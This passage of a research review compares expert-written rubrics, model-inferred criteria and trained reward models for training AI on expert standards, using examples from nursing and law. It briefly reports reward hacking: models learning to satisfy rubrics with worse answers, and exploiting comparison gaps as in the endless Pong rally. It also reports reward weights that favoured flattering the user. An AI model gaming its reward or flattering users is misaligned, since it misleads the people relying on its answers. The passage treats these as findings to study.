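The judgements also differ from those the hospital would collect. A citation count partly measures attention, and a forum's upvotes combine the tastes of many people who never agreed on a standard. Nurses who compare two notes side by side would give cleaner data, but less of it.

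A full model needs many examples to improve on written criteria. On two tasks about answers that had won a reward, the full model was trained on about 19,000 answers. With an eighth of that data, it added nothing measurable to the written criteria once the researchers had accounted for accidental cues. Its advantage appeared only with more data and was still growing with the full set. A hospital with a few hundred comparisons might therefore find that its reward model predicts no better than a good rubric.

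The full model's advantage can also fade over time. Spangher and colleagues retrained it on earlier years and tested it on later ones. Its AUC for predicting which press releases would get news coverage was 0.066 lower than when it was trained on all years, and it did worse than the written criteria. The drop was 0.042 for jokes, which removed nearly all of its lead over the criteria, and about 0.01 on three other tasks. The criteria's AUC never fell by more than 0.03, but this test favours the criteria because the researchers had used data from all the years to find them.

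### Lawyers who graded and compared

The closest comparison using experts comes from law. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), practising lawyers evaluated answers to 30 legal tasks, with the answers written at three levels of quality. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, reports that the lawyers' pairwise choices recovered the order of the three levels almost perfectly, while their rubric scores barely recovered it. Lawyers using the rubric also agreed with one another only moderately. GPT-5.4 matched the lawyers' rankings better when it compared answers than when it applied the rubric.

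This is strong evidence that comparing answers is a better way to rank them. It is less clear what it implies about written criteria, because the lawyers with a rubric also had to judge each answer on its own. Judging works one at a time made Zhao and colleagues' painting specialists agree less closely, even though they considered the same qualities as when they compared works.

*JudgmentBench* suggests that its rubrics may have been inadequate, or may not have covered how the three levels differed. *SoK* cites a study of US law exams in which a judge model that compared answers using a rubric did as well as one that scored each answer against it. Nobody seems to have tested comparisons in which the expert gives a reason for each criterion. The hospital could easily try this by asking a nurse which note is better on each criterion and then which is better overall.

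It may also matter who writes the rubric. Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics written by a language model with access to reference answers worked as well as doctors' rubrics, but *JudgmentBench* points out that such results come from fields with unusually clean reference answers. Rezaei and colleagues found that rubrics written by people beat model-written ones on seven of nine measures.

### A filter for biases and standards alike

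Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, fitted a rubric and ordinary reward models to the same preferences. They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn Anthropic's constitution into 329 criteria and used 89 of them. They then used regression to find the weights that best predicted how a language model had ranked a set of answers.

They deliberately corrupted some of the preferences. The task was to choose which of two jobs to recommend to a person. One job was held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. With increasing probability, they switched preferences for the less stereotypical job to the stereotypical one. They then used each kind of reward to select answers and trained models on those answers.

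The models trained with ordinary reward models became much more likely to give stereotypical recommendations, and this spread to film recommendations. The models trained with the rubric barely changed. One of the rubric's criteria covered treating people differently because of their gender, but no criterion recorded which gender benefited, so the regression could penalise different treatment but had almost no way to learn a preference for stereotypes.

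The rubric also showed that, for one of the three models tested, the fitted weights rewarded agreeing with the user's opinion, although the constitution discourages flattery. The researchers changed that weight, and the trained model became less sensitive to what the user thought. With an ordinary reward model, someone would first have had to suspect the problem and design a test for it.

This protection and the articulability gap both arise because a reward built from written criteria can't easily capture anything the criteria don't represent, whether that is a prejudice or a nurse's unstated sense of proportion. Whether the hospital should want such a filter depends on whether it thinks its nurses' choices reflect more prejudice or more of that unstated sense of proportion.

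Two features of the experiment limit what it shows. The preferences came from language models, so the experiment could not test whether a rubric misses part of an expert's standard. The researchers also selected from a fixed set of answers, so the model could not find new ways to exploit the rubric during training. Mahmoud and colleagues gave their models that chance, and the models learned to satisfy rubrics with answers that judges otherwise liked less.

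### The routes side by side

The table compares criteria that experts state, criteria that a language model infers from judgements, and a reward model trained on choices. "Evidence" means that someone has measured the result, though often in a different field or with people who weren't experts. "Argument" means that the claim follows from how the method works.

| | Criteria from elicitation | Criteria inferred from judgements | Reward model trained on choices |
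|---|---|---|---|
| Expert time | Evidence: 28 to 38 hours of interviews for one disease (Militello) | Argument: little if the judgements are already on file, plus time to review the list | Evidence: 108 hours to rank 150 paintings (Zhao and colleagues). Argument: scoring new work takes more comparisons |
| Share of the standard captured | Unknown | Evidence: typically 61% to over 85% of what a full model predicts, depending on the field (Spangher and colleagues) | Evidence: usually the most, given thousands of examples, but less than human reviewers know |
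| Inspectability | Argument: experts can read and correct each criterion | Evidence: readable features exposed a preference for toxic answers (Movva and colleagues) | Evidence: biases remained in leading models until someone tested for them (Fein and colleagues) |
| Transfer to new cases | Argument: a stated reason can cover cases that nobody has judged | Evidence: AUC fell by at most 0.03 on later years | Evidence: held up on three tasks and lost its lead on two |
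| Behaviour under optimisation | Argument: the model sacrifices omitted qualities that compete with stated ones (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell) | Argument: the same, and it may also pursue criteria that only happen to fit | Evidence: the model exploits gaps in the comparisons, as in the endless Pong rally (Christiano and colleagues) |
| Handling of disagreement | Evidence: separate criteria show where wording is vague (Rair and colleagues) | Argument: it blends opposing views unless someone analyses each group separately | Argument: it also blends them, and the scores don't show that anyone disagreed |

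The unknown cell matters most to anyone deciding whether to pay for interviews. To fill it, researchers would have to give each route the same number of hours from comparable experts. One group of nurses would go through interviews, think-aloud sessions and contrasting cases, and the researchers would write a rubric from the results. Another group would spend the same amount of time choosing between notes, and those choices would train a reward model. A language model would also infer criteria from the choices, to separate the value of interviewing from the value of having a rubric. The researchers would then test how well all three predict new choices by nurses who had taken no part, and repeat the test on notes from models trained with each.

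*JudgmentBench* proposes running part of this experiment in law by training one reward model on the lawyers' rubric scores and another on their choices, then comparing the models on new tasks. This would show whether scoring or comparing gives better training data, but because the lawyers were given the rubrics, it would not show how much of their standard an interviewer could have helped them put into words.
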